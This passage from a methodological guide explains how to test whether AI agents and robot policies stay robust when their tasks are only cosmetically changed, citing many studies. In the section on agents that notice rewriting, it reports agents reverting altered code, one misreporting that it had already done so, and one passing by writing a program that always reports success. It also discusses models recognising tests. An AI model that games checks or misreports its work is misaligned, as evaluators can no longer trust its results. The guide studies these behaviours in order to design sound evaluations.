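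By the strict standard, renaming a local variable is cosmetic, but planting a decoy changes the information a search returns. Since each variant mixed three randomly chosen rewrites, we can't tell from the average drops how much each kind of rewrite contributed.

### Agents that notice the rewriting

Some agents recognised that the code had been changed and undid the change. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 looked through the project's history, saw that the latest commit (a saved set of changes) had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. In another run, Qwen 3.6-27B decided to do the same, but reported several times that it had restored the earlier version before it actually did.

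This could be sensible for a developer, but it ruins the measurement. After the reset the agent is working on the original code, so its success shows nothing about the variant. Mahmud and colleagues found that agents often did this when a variant contained too many decoys, so they limited each decoy rewrite to about ten files, which kept the variants believable but made the test milder.

Noticing the change can also affect a run, even if the agent doesn't undo it. Claude Opus 4.5 spent effort deciphering needlessly complicated conditions and then simplified them in its fix, which gave it more chances to introduce an error. Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail near text that a rewrite had split in two. It attributed the failure to the split, concluded that its own work was correct and submitted a faulty fix. Mahmud and colleagues read only 20 runs closely and chose many of them because something unusual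 had happened, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such effects occur.

A tester can make detection less likely by building each variant into the project's first commit, so that the commit history doesn't show the change. The tester should also record every command that restores old files and report the runs that include such commands separately.

Another answer is to use more natural rewrites. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers make in real projects, such as moving repeated statements into a shared helper function. They told an agent which edit they had made and let it rewrite the code before starting work. The agent regained 25.9 percentage points of its lost success rate on artificial rewrites, but only 3.5 on natural ones.

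Natural rewrites are harder to control than artificial ones. A fixed script makes the artificial rewrites, but a language model makes the natural ones anew in each project, so a tester has to check every result.

### Why one rewritten program confuses agents and another doesn't

Zhu and colleagues tested whether such edits could protect software from attackers. Their agents had to find a security flaw in a C or C++ project and produce an input that made the program crash. The average success rate across six combinations of model and scaffold fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the rewritten code.

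Two real commits differed only in that a programmer had moved two function calls into a helper, which placed them in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version. In the later version, it failed to connect the two calls, followed a false lead and used up its budget.

Another study from October 2026 found almost no loss of accuracy. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put 610 single-line faults into short Python programs and asked three agents to name the faulty line. Without running any code, the agents found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs and 96.7% to 99.9% in 3,022 rewritten programs.

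| | Mahmud and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Daxerer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task | Fix a reported problem | Find an input that triggers a security flaw | Name the faulty line |
| Code to search | A whole project | A whole project | One short program |
| Rewrites | 14, made by script | 21, made by a language model | 5 fixed combinations of simpler rewrites |
| Effect on success | Falls of up to 6.7 points | From 32.8% to 20.4% | Falls of up to 1.5 points |

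The most obvious explanation is the amount of searching. The original short programs had a median length of 8 to 19 lines, depending on their difficulty, and the agent received the whole program at once, so a new helper function couldn't hide anything from it. In a large project the agent has to decide which files to open, so separating two related lines can make it look in the wrong place. Daxerer and colleagues say that their findings don't carry over directly to projects with many files.

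The kind of rewrite also matters. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks after natural and artificial edits to the code. Its success rate was 63.3% on the original code and averaged 36.8% after natural edits and 49.7% after six artificial ones. Among the artificial edits, confusing variable names lowered the rate to 23.3% and replacing loops with recursive functions lowered it to 31.6%, while the other four left it at about 61%.

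Yet the type of rewrite can't fully explain the results. In the short programs, replacing variable names with single letters made no measurable difference. Single letters, unlike confusing names, carry no false information, but they also matter less when the agent can read every line that uses them.

Some of the loss in the vulnerability study may come from how the researchers chose their tasks. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved on the original code. If an agent's success depends partly on how the code is arranged, this choice favours arrangements that suit the agent, and almost any change will look harmful.

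Zhu and colleagues also reversed four of the edits, for example by moving the contents of helper functions back to where the program used them. Success on four tasks fell from 50.0% to between 0% and 33.3%, although reversing a confusing edit might be expected to help. They conclude that the edit matters more than its direction, but biased selection would produce the same pattern. Four tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

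Mahmud and colleagues also chose issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of the four models in one scaffold but the smallest in the other, so selection can't fully explain those results. Daxerer and colleagues drew their programs at random. A tester can avoid this selection bias by choosing tasks without looking at the agent's results, or by using only its results on a randomly selected version of each task.

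The checks on the rewritten code differ too. Daxerer and colleagues accepted a variant only if the rewritten correct program passed all its tests, the rewritten faulty program failed at exactly the same point as before, and repairing the marked line fixed it. Zhu and colleagues ran each project's tests and replayed the known crash input, which confirms that one solution still works. But the original program might also crash on other inputs, and an edit that adds a safety check could block some of them, leaving the agent fewer ways to succeed.

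Even with the careful checks, some rewrites added code that looked like a fault. Most of the small loss in the short programs came from rewrites that restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations, such as "not not finished". On those programs, two of the agents blamed a doubly negated condition in about 70% of their new errors. The agents knew that the program contained one fault, and some of the real faults were added or missing negations. When the researchers encouraged the agents to run the code, the gap between original and rewritten programs almost vanished.

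A stricter grading rule could have made the loss look much larger. The rewrites split the faulty statement over several lines in 47% of cases, and an agent might name any of them. Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of these lines as correct. If they had accepted only the line with the altered expression, the drop for one agent, Luna 6, would have been 8.8 points instead of 1.5. They examined 135 of the answers that the stricter rule would have rejected, and in 133 the agent had correctly explained the fault.

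## Checking that nothing structural has changed

Daxerer and colleagues could check each short program by running it. Agent tasks need more than one check, because each check covers only part of a task. The seven checks below are ordered from strongest to weakest, where a stronger check covers more of the task's states and relies less on judgement. The tester should start with the strongest check the task allows, then add others to cover what it misses.

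### Seven checks and their gaps

The strongest check is a proof based on how the tester built the variant. A variant that consists of the original program inside a thin translating layer satisfies the isomorphism equations everywhere, provided that the layer translates one-to-one, handles every message in both directions and never reads the hidden state. A script can test the first condition by translating every logged message forwards and back and checking that the original text returns. The proof does not cover difficulty, or anything the equations leave out, such as the length of the text. Similarly, *VeriWorld* (2026), a set of tasks in simulated 3D spaces, includes machine-checked proofs that a route to the goal exists, but no check that an agent can finish within the step limit.

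The next check is replay, which works even when the tester can't inspect the code. The tester takes a recorded successful run, translates each call and runs it on the variant, beginning from the matching starting state. After each call, a script must compare both the hidden state and the page with the original's. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of whether agents can undo their mistakes on a computer, similarly counts a recovery as successful only if the hidden state and the visible screen both match the target.

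Any random events must also match. *ContractBench* (2026), whose tasks involve expiry times and rate limits, uses a single starting number, or seed, to fix every random element. It includes a task only if the task's reference solution passes on all ten seeds, and all 33 solutions did.

Replay catches calls that have a new effect, calls that the variant no longer accepts, and checkers that reject correct work. It misses changes to rules that no recorded run triggered, so the tester should replay failures and detours too. It can also miss extra information on the page, because the recorded calls stay the same whatever the page shows.

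A reference solver searches each version for its shortest solution, considering even routes that no recorded run took. It catches an added scroll, a new shortcut or a task that has become impossible. But it would miss the lapsing reservation, because the shortest solution is three calls in both versions. Counting all solutions would reveal the change. If the agent always gives the right inputs and may reserve more than once, 111 different sequences of calls confirm the order within six steps in the original task, but only 81 do when reservations lapse.

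A solver that can read the hidden state also misses changes in the information shown to the agent, because it finds the same solutions whether or not the page shows what the agent needs. To catch these changes, the solver must work only from what the agent can see.

Running the same tests on both versions is a weaker check, because the tests cover only the cases someone chose to include. The rewritten codebases passed their tests even though some rewrites gave agents more to read and search. The tests are still worth running, since they can reach parts of a program that agents seldom use.

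The success checker needs its own tests, including runs that ought to fail. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, tests each of its 300 tasks by replaying a stored optimal plan, which always earned full marks, and by scoring the task with no agent running, which always earned zero. By contrast, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the checker could not distinguish a reasoned refusal from no work. *UndoBench* (2026) tests its checkers with runs that repeat an action, omit one, put actions in the wrong order or corrupt the final state.

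These tests can mislead if the reference is faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to reproduce a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program reported success in all the agent's trials, even for comparisons that were plainly false. The agent wrote a program that always reported success, and it received full marks.

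Human performance can show that a variant is readable and solvable, as it did for most of the Atari variations, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the variant is harder for a model. Bai and colleagues took their students' perfect success rate as a sign that the altered websites were not fundamentally harder. But the students took more steps when clicks failed or pop-ups appeared, so some of the alterations added work. Opoku and Banahene (2026) also point out in *CleanScore* that human difficulty ratings can't bound how much a particular model's accuracy will change.

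A control agent is usually more informative about difficulty, because it shares more of the tested agent's limitations. Gu and colleagues used models in this way when they tried the renamed tools before training. Average scores can hide changes, so *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures fidelity, the share of questions on which an unexposed model gets the same result in both versions. If a model answers only the first two of five questions correctly in the original and only the last two in the variant, its accuracy is 40% both times, but the fidelity is 20%. Low fidelity doesn't prove that the variant is faulty, but the tester should reread the questions whose results changed. If the agent's results vary between runs, the tester should compare fidelity with the agreement between two runs of the original.

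It can be hard to find an agent that has never seen the original. Opoku and Banahene used unfamiliar tasks instead. They wrote 60 maths problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, reworded them under the same rules as the public ones, and measured how much the rewording alone changed each model's accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 3.3 percentage points in nine of ten combinations of model and subject, and rose by 8.8 points in the tenth. The margins of error were 5 to 12 points, so the researchers recommend a control set at least as large as the main sample. For the order task, a tester could invent similar tasks with new tools, rename those tools too, and see how much the agent's score changes.

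Having a person or language model judge whether two versions are equivalent is the weakest check, because the verdict is an opinion and false alarms were common in the rewording studies. Judges are still useful for changes that a replay would miss, such as a new phrase that makes a request sound urgent. But they can assess only what the tester shows them, which is often the two requests and not the software behind the tools.

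### Eight kinds of leak

It helps to plan the audit around what could have changed, so the table gives one symptom and one check for each kind of structural leak.

| What leaks | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | The same call leaves the database in a different state | Replay recorded runs, including failures, and compare the state after every call |
| Information | The agent skips a call it used to need, or has to guess something it used to know | Change only the hidden state and see whether both versions' pages change at the same points |
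| Available actions | A successful run includes a call with no counterpart in the original | List the calls that each version accepts in matching states |
| Effort | Runs succeed as often but take more steps or more text | Compare the shortest solutions and the number of tokens |
| Incentives or permissions | The agent starts asking for approval, or stops asking | Have a reader list what each version permits and what is at stake |
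| Solvability | Every agent fails, even on tasks that should be easy | Run a reference solution within the step limit |
| Scoring | Doing nothing passes, or correct work fails | Give the checker both correct and deliberately wrong runs |
| Signs that the task is a test | The agent mentions being tested more often in one version | Ask a separate model whether each version looks like a test, and compare the answers |

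A symptom is a reason to look for a leak, but it doesn't prove there is one. An agent might take more steps because of a leak or because the new names confuse it. The checks can separate these explanations because they examine the task itself. Most of them need no results from the agent being tested.

Wording about goals and permissions needs particular care. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of 11 simulated work settings and recorded how often 23 language models did something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. Four features had the largest effects:

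- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goals conflicted with people's
- whether the instructions told it to avoid conduct that people would disapprove of
- whether the instructions encouraged it to act independently or to consult people

Irrelevant filler, the date and the names of formatting tags were not among them. A tester who rewrites a task's background story should therefore check that the new version doesn't add a phrase such as "use your own judgement".

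A variant can also look more like a test than the original did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, using the internal activity of each of six models. This doesn't show that the models acted on the difference, but some agents do respond to signs of tampering, such as those that noticed rewritten code and restored the original code.

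Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small language models to decide whether prompts were tests and explain why. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up more than 90% of the reasons. As models approached 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, while recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. The reasons the models gave may differ from what affects their behaviour during a task, but names like `tool_7` and "wug" are the kind of artificial input that the smaller models cited. The original may look like a test too, so the tester should compare how much the two versions look like tests instead of trying to remove every sign of a test.

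### Agents that pass by ignoring the input

Even a variant that preserves structure perfectly can give a misleading result, because an agent that never uses an instruction will behave the same way however the tester rewords it. Testers can detect this with a sensitivity control, a change that should alter the agent's behavior, such as moving the object a robot has to grasp.

LIBERO-Plus, the robot study that varied lighting and camera angles, shows why this check matters. It also reworded the instructions, for example by calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered the success rate by an average of 25.3 percentage points across the ten models, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT seemed fairly stable, falling from 97.1% to 81.5%.

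The researchers then left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded nearly as often in the Object suite, where the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. When they instead changed the item named in the instruction and updated the success checker to match, the success rate fell almost to zero. The robot still picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction said butter, so its apparent stability had come from ignoring the instruction.

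Changing the requested object is the more informative of the two controls. A robot might succeed without an instruction because the scene makes the task obvious, but it can't reliably follow a new request without using the words. Recording what the robot does when it fails also helps. If it picks up the soup when asked for the butter, that suggests it ignored the request. If it reaches for the butter and drops it, that suggests trouble with grasping.

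Later results show that the models' tendency to ignore instructions completely, which Fei and colleagues reported, depends on the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares the Object suite with the Goal suite. Each Object task has its own arrangement of items, so the robot can identify the task from the scene. In the Goal suite, one scene supports ten goals, so the robot needs the instruction to identify which one to pursue.

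Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene fixed and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in that scene. In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of runs. In the Object suite, it completed the new task in 0% to 1% of runs and nearly always completed the old one instead.

With a blank or meaningless instruction, the model still succeeded in 97% to 100% of Object runs. In the Goal suite, it completed the requested task in only 10% to 13% of runs, because it performed the same default task whatever the request. That is about the rate expected when one goal in ten matches the default. Fei and colleagues, by contrast, reported a significant loss from blank instructions only in the suite of long tasks. The collapse in the Goal suite is easier to explain, since only the instruction tells the robot what to do. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action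 Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a modified version of the policy π0. When every instruction became a generic command such as "do something", the policy succeeded in 96.2% of Object tasks and 5.4% of Goal tasks.

A policy can also ignore the instruction in only some runs. Another policy, π0.5, completed the swapped instruction in 28% of Object runs, the old task in 30% and neither in 42%.

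These results change how one should interpret the rewording scores. In the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of Object tasks with reworded instructions but only 53.2% of Goal tasks. The overall score of 79.5% includes tasks where the robot hardly needed the instruction. Rewording reduced success most in the Goal suite, where the instruction was essential. A tester should measure sensitivity to wording on tasks that an agent can't solve without reading the request.

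The same precaution applies to the order task. If the page lists only order 4417, an agent that always processes the order on the page will pass every rewording test. The tester can list orders 4417 and 4418 together, and request 4417 in some trials and 4418 in others. An agent that confirms 4417 whichever order is requested isn't using the number in the request.

Testers can also check whether the test can detect the dependence they are looking for. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the exact wording of some test questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points on that wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases that weren't in the training data. A test that compares the original with a paraphrase would detect only the difference of about 6 points and miss most of the advantage from training. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model was never trained on the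 questions.

### Auditing a new order page

Suppose the shop now has three warehouses, and `reserve` needs the name of a warehouse as well as an item code. Each item is in only one warehouse and is equally likely to be in any of the three. On the original page, the agent has to find the right warehouse by trying to reserve the item, because the environment rejects a reservation at a warehouse that doesn't have it. The tester makes a new layout with different fonts, larger buttons and a side panel that shows each warehouse's stock from the start.

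The tester first considers a proof by construction. The new page reads stock records that the old page never displayed, so it isn't a pure translation of the old one. That should already raise suspicion, but the tester continues because the tools and the database code are unchanged.

Next, the tester replays a successful run. In that run, the agent called `lookup`, tried the north warehouse and was rejected, then reserved the item at the south warehouse and confirmed the order. Every call has the same effect on the new page, and the success checker passes the run. The replay script also confirms that everything on the old page appears somewhere on the new one, but it doesn't check whether the new page contains anything extra.

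A solver with access to the hidden state finds no difference either. It can read the item's location, so its shortest solution takes three calls in both versions. The total number of solutions is also the same, because changing the layout doesn't change what any call does. The existing software tests pass for the same reason.

The tester finds the leak by running the information check on three copies of each version that differ only in which warehouse has the item. The original shows the same opening page in all three copies, but the new layout shows a different page in each. The observation map can't be one-to-one, because one original page now corresponds to three new ones. Before making any calls, an ideal observer would give each warehouse a one-in-three chance in the original but would already know which warehouse has the item in the new layout.

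The extra information also makes the task easier. On the original page, the best strategy takes three, four or five calls, depending on how soon the agent finds the right warehouse. With the same discount as before, the average return is (0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) / 3, or about 0.73. On the new page, three calls are always enough, so the return is 0.81. A competent agent finishes within six steps on either page, so its success rate would be 100% on both.

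The leak could even hide a weakness. Suppose the new layout leads the agent to waste one step per run by clicking the wrong button. The stock panel saves one step on average, so the agent would average four steps on both pages. A tester who looked only at success rates and average steps would conclude that the layout had no effect.

An agent might also not use the panel. Xie and Alanwar added a coloured square to every training image for one robot policy, with a different colour identifying each task. Removing the square or changing its colour during testing altered the results by no more than 5 percentage points, so the policy had not learned to use it. Unchanged behaviour therefore can't show that a variant contains no extra information, and another agent may well use the panel.

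### What to do with a variant that fails

There are three options, and the tester should choose among them before seeing the tested agent's scores.

1. Repair the variant if the tester can remove the leak and keep the intended change in appearance. Here, the panel could show "unknown" for each warehouse until the agent tries to reserve there. The tester should then repeat the whole audit, because a repair can introduce a new leak.
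2. Reclassify it as structural if the change is worth studying and the tester can describe it fully. The page with early stock levels could test whether agents make use of helpful information. Its results should stay out of any average for cosmetic changes.
3. Drop it if neither option works, or if the tester can't find out why it failed.

The timing of the check matters because scores influence which variants a tester re-inspects. Suppose eight of 40 variants have leaks, four that make the task harder and four that make it easier. If the tester re-inspects only the variants on which the agent did badly, they will probably remove the four harder ones but keep the four easier ones, which will make the agent look more robust than it is.

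Searching for failures causes the opposite problem, which Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. If a tester keeps adjusting one version until an agent misbehaves, some of that result is luck, and the behaviour will probably be less common in almost any new version. The researchers reduced this risk by trying their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of settings and models. Someone running an invariance test likewise should not keep revising a variant until the tested agent fails, but can use a separate agent to find practical faults.

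Some faults will appear only after the runs. The tester should then apply the same correction to every agent and report the results from before and after the correction. Opoku and Banahene did something similar when they discovered that their length limit had cut off 40.7% of one model's answers to the maths questions. They recorded the new settings before rerunning the model, then published the new results beside the old ones.

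## Building a graded set of perturbations

An audited variant can show that an agent fails when its tools are renamed, but not how many names had to change before it failed. For that, the tester needs a graded battery, a planned set of variants covering several kinds of change at several severity levels.

The tester begins by choosing the kinds of change. Each needs a scale on which a single quantity rises from level to level. A battery for the order task might look like this:

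| Kind of change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | One of three replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
| Wording of the request | A fifth of the words replaced | Two fifths | Three fifths |
| Page background | 10% darker | 20% darker | 30% darker |
| Position of the buttons | 20 pixels away | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Irrelevant sentences | One | Two | Three |

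Each level should keep the changes from the level below and add to them. If level 1 renames `lookup` and level 2 renames only the other two tools, an agent that depends on the name `lookup` will fail the easier level and pass the harder one.

Gupta's scale for reworded requests doesn't measure a single quantity, because its higher levels add new kinds of change. If success falls from one level to the next, the tester can't tell whether the amount of rewording or one of the new kinds of change caused the drop.

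The tester should fix the levels, and the score that counts as a failure, before running the agent under test. A pilot can help to choose them. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), a study of how language models deteriorate during training, tried a disturbance at one, two, four and eight times its basic strength on a single training run. The target, set beforehand, was to raise the model's prediction error by at least 0.30. The first three strengths raised it by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11, and the last by 0.44. In two more runs at that same strength, the error rose by 0.45 and 0.43.

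As with rewordings, the first round of tests should change one thing at a time and leave combinations for later.

### What makes one level stronger than another

For text, the simplest scale is the share of symbols that change, such as the share of names replaced in the disguised Blocksworld tasks. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied a character-based version to school maths problems:

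severity = 1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. A language model wrote the variants, and Golsefid graded each one by its measured severity instead of the level requested. If the model was asked for level 3 but produced a level 2 change, the variant counted as level 2. This is good practice whenever a model writes the variants, because it may not follow the requested strength.

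The formula measures only how much the text changed, so it can give a low severity to an edit that reverses the meaning. Turning "Do not phone Bob." into "Do phone Bob." leaves 13 matching characters in each sentence, or 26 of the combined 30, so the severity is only 0.13. Golsefid therefore checked meaning separately, and 4,473 of 5,673 candidates passed all the checks.

Embedding distance is meant to track meaning more closely. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the tester compares the vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports average similarities between paraphrased robot instructions and the originals of 0.95 for an easy set, 0.86 for a hard set and 0.81 for a set held back for later testing. But a set written to be adversarial averaged 0.91, the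 same as an ordinary set of model-written paraphrases, so equal distance doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. The scale also depends on which embedding model the tester uses.

For images and robots, the tester can use physical magnitudes such as degrees, centimetres or pixels. Anyone can reproduce these, and they don't depend on an agent's results. Equal steps may still have very different effects. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) rotated the camera image for two robot policies. As the angle rose from 18 to 30 degrees, one policy did steadily worse while the other held up well.

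None of these scales measures different kinds of change in a common unit, so a level 2 can be compared only with other levels of the same kind. Matching by edit distance, as Zhang and Guo did in their rewording study, can make two sets of text edits comparable in size, but it can't show whether replacing two tool names is a bigger change than darkening a page by 20%.

### When failures define the levels

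A measured failure rate seems to solve this problem, because it puts every kind of change on one scale. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues ran four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) on 10,030 altered robot tasks and graded each task by how many models solved it. All four models solved the level 1 tasks, three solved the level 2 tasks, and so on down to level 5, which none solved.

They then plotted the models' success against these levels and described the horizontal axis as the intensity of the perturbation. The decline is circular for the four models whose results set the levels. Their average success must be 100% at level 1, then 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at levels 2 to 5, whatever the perturbations are and even if the models succeed at random.

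The levels don't fix a fifth model's results in advance, but they still describe how hard the tasks were for the first four, so a lighting change at level 4 may be physically milder than one at level 2. The researchers had also removed candidate tasks that all or most of their baseline models solved, so success rates on the benchmark are probably lower than on a random sample of the same changes.

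A tester can use failure rates to choose which tests to run first, or to set the range of perturbations in a pilot with other agents. The tester should then describe each level by what changed, and report the failure rate as the result.

### LIBERO-MOR: 22 perturbations at three levels

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines most of its levels by physical settings or counts. It uses the 40 standard LIBERO robot tasks and 22 perturbations. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, three the commands sent to its motors, and two the objects in the scene.

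Each of the 22 perturbations has three levels, and each policy attempted all 40 tasks at every level of every perturbation with five random seeds, for 13,200 altered runs per policy. With 200 unchanged runs per policy, the total across seven policies is 93,800 runs. Each altered run differs in one way from an unchanged run with the same task and seed. All runs use the original success checker.

| Policy | Success on unchanged tasks (%) | Average success under perturbation (%) |
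|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 |

These averages don't measure cosmetic invariance, because most of the perturbations change the task structure.

| Effect on the task | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic, at least when mild | Brightness, shadow, image compression, paraphrase |
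| Doubtful | Shifted camera, added objects, added clauses in the instruction |
| Removes or corrupts information | Image noise, motion blur, defocus blur, splashes, occlusion, camera shake, ambiguous instruction, typos, noisy joint readings, noisy gripper readings, missing readings |
| Alters control | Noisy commands, delayed commands, dropped commands, changed friction and mass |

The strongest occlusion hides about 40% of the image. The ambiguous instructions can omit the words that identify the right bowl, while the checker still requires that bowl. The doubtful changes need closer checking at each level because an added object may block the arm and an added clause may read as a second request.

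Even when most levels of a perturbation are cosmetic, the strongest may not be. UniVLA's success rate fell from 50.5% at JPEG quality 90 to 24% at quality 50 and 5% at quality 20. But five of the other policies still scored between 59.5% and 65% at quality 20, so the images kept enough detail for them. UniVLA's drop therefore probably reflects its own dependence on fine detail.

### Four shapes of response

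The same battery produced very different curves.

| Policy and change | Unchanged (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 92.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, added clauses | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| π0.5, added objects | 97.0 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT's performance declined gradually as the blur grew from 5 to 9 to 15 pixels. Adding a single clause to the instruction made it fail almost every task, so its breaking point lies below the mildest wording change tested, and finding it would take a shorter or plainer clause. The tasks were still possible with the clause, since five other policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of the success they had without it.

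TBD-VLA's performance was flat across blur levels. π0.5 did better as the number of added objects rose from one to three to five, even though adding more objects is nominally a stronger change.

Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals may come from chance, quirks of particular tasks or lucky side effects. Each score covers 200 runs, so one changed outcome moves it by half a point. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the reversal with added objects, because all seven policies did better with five than with three. Perhaps the extra objects ended up where they interfered less. Recordings of the paired runs could show whether they did.

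The scale for missing joint and gripper readings has a different problem. At level 1, the robot receives the previous reading in place of 10% of its readings. At level 2, it receives zeros in place of half of them, and at level 3, in place of all of them. A drop in performance between the first two levels could therefore come from losing more readings or from receiving zeros instead of previous readings. UniVLA and GR00T-N1.7 did slightly better at each step, which suggests that they hardly used these readings.

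**A missing zero level**

Golsefid marks a model's "Collapse Point" at the first level where accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline. For π0.5, that threshold would be 77.6%. At the mildest level, it scored between 60.5% and 76% under all 22 perturbations, so by this rule it collapsed at the first level of every one. Saving the image at JPEG quality 90, a change few people would notice, lowered its accuracy by 22.5 points, while adding five extra objects lowered it by only four.

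So many similar losses suggest a shared cause, possibly in the software that runs the altered tasks. Chen and colleagues report no zero-strength control, which would run the tasks through the same software with the strength of the change set to zero. If success stayed near 97%, the mild changes would be the cause of the losses. If it fell to about 75%, much of the reported loss would have another cause. The same control would show whether TBD-VLA's curve is flat because any amount of blur lowers its success by 30 points or because blur has almost no effect.

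### How many combinations to test

Suppose a battery has five kinds of change with four levels each, including the unchanged one. Testing every combination requires 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of the task. Changing one thing at a time requires only 16: the unchanged task plus three changed levels of each kind.

Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 106 cells. There are ten ways to choose two of the five kinds of change, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of altered levels, so the pairs add 90 cells to the 16 needed to vary one kind at a time. At 20 runs per cell, varying one kind at a time takes 320 runs, adding the pairs brings this to 2,120, and the full design, which tests every combination, takes 20,480. For LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations at four levels each, the full design would have about 17.6 trillion cells.

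A covering array takes fewer tests than testing each pair of perturbations separately. *TestifAI* (2026) describes it as a small set of tests in which every combination of levels for any two perturbations appears at least once. For five kinds of perturbation at four levels each, 16 tests are enough. But if one of those tests is the unchanged task, each of the other 15 must change four of the five kinds at once, so when the agent fails, the tester still has to find out which changes mattered.

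Fei and colleagues' combination test shows what pairs can add. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 pairs. With a new background it succeeded in 85.75% of runs, and with a moved camera in 57.3%. If the two changes didn't interact, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. Starting from the model's 97.1% on unchanged tasks, the expected rate for both together is

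0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971 = 0.506, or 50.6%.

The actual rate was 37.7%. A new background lowered the rate by about 11 points on its own but by almost 20 once the camera had moved, so testing each change separately had understated the background's importance.

By the same calculation, all 15 pairs fell short of expectation by 3 to 13 points. The researchers' own test found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of them, and five remain significant after a strict correction for running 15 tests. New lighting with a new background is the only pair in which both changes are mostly cosmetic. It reached 67.1%, against an expected 72.5%, and its interaction was not significant. The clearest interactions all involved a moved camera or image noise, so they are weaker evidence about purely cosmetic combinations.

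Larger combinations of perturbations reduce performance more but are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 robot policies under three combinations, which drew on one, two and three broad categories of change. The policies kept an average of 16.5%, 8.5% and 2.9% of their unperturbed performance. But the number of individual changes also rose, from two to four to eight, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of categories alone. The researchers had also picked settings and combinations that badly hurt two of the 12 policies in a pilot, so severity was again defined by failures.

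### Why the strongest level is not enough

Testers can save time by running only the strongest level if a pass there means the agent would also pass every milder one. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, checked whether this holds for models that answer questions about pictures. They combined five kinds of image change with five kinds of text change, each at four levels, which gave 400 combinations per question.

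Two Qwen models were each tested with changes to both image and text, using only questions the model had answered correctly in the original and in all 40 tests that changed only the image or only the text. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, but the failures were spread widely enough that one model failed at least once on 29% of its questions and the other on 26%. Among the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% respectively still failed at some milder combination.

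About 90% of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes turned into failures, so most of the failures weren't random. They arose partly because Wan and Wang made a fresh set of edits for each level, so a typo at level 3 could hit a word that level 4 left alone. Building each level on the previous one would remove this source of unevenness, but not all the others.

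Testing the strongest combinations first is still sensible. With 25 extra tests per question, this approach found 65% and 68% of the vulnerable questions for the two models, compared with 53% and 57% for covering arrays. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found 80% for both. Past failures can therefore guide the order of testing without defining the levels.

### Finding where the agent breaks

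Suppose the tester can darken the order page's background in 32 small steps, and the text stays easy to read even at the last one. The tester can begin with steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, since testing all 32 would be wasteful.

If the agent passes at steps 8 and 16 but fails at 24 and 32, the break probably lies between 16 and 24. The tester tries the midpoint, step 20, and the agent passes. It then fails at 22 and at 21. These seven tests place the break between steps 20 and 21, if each includes enough repeated runs to tell a pass from a failure.

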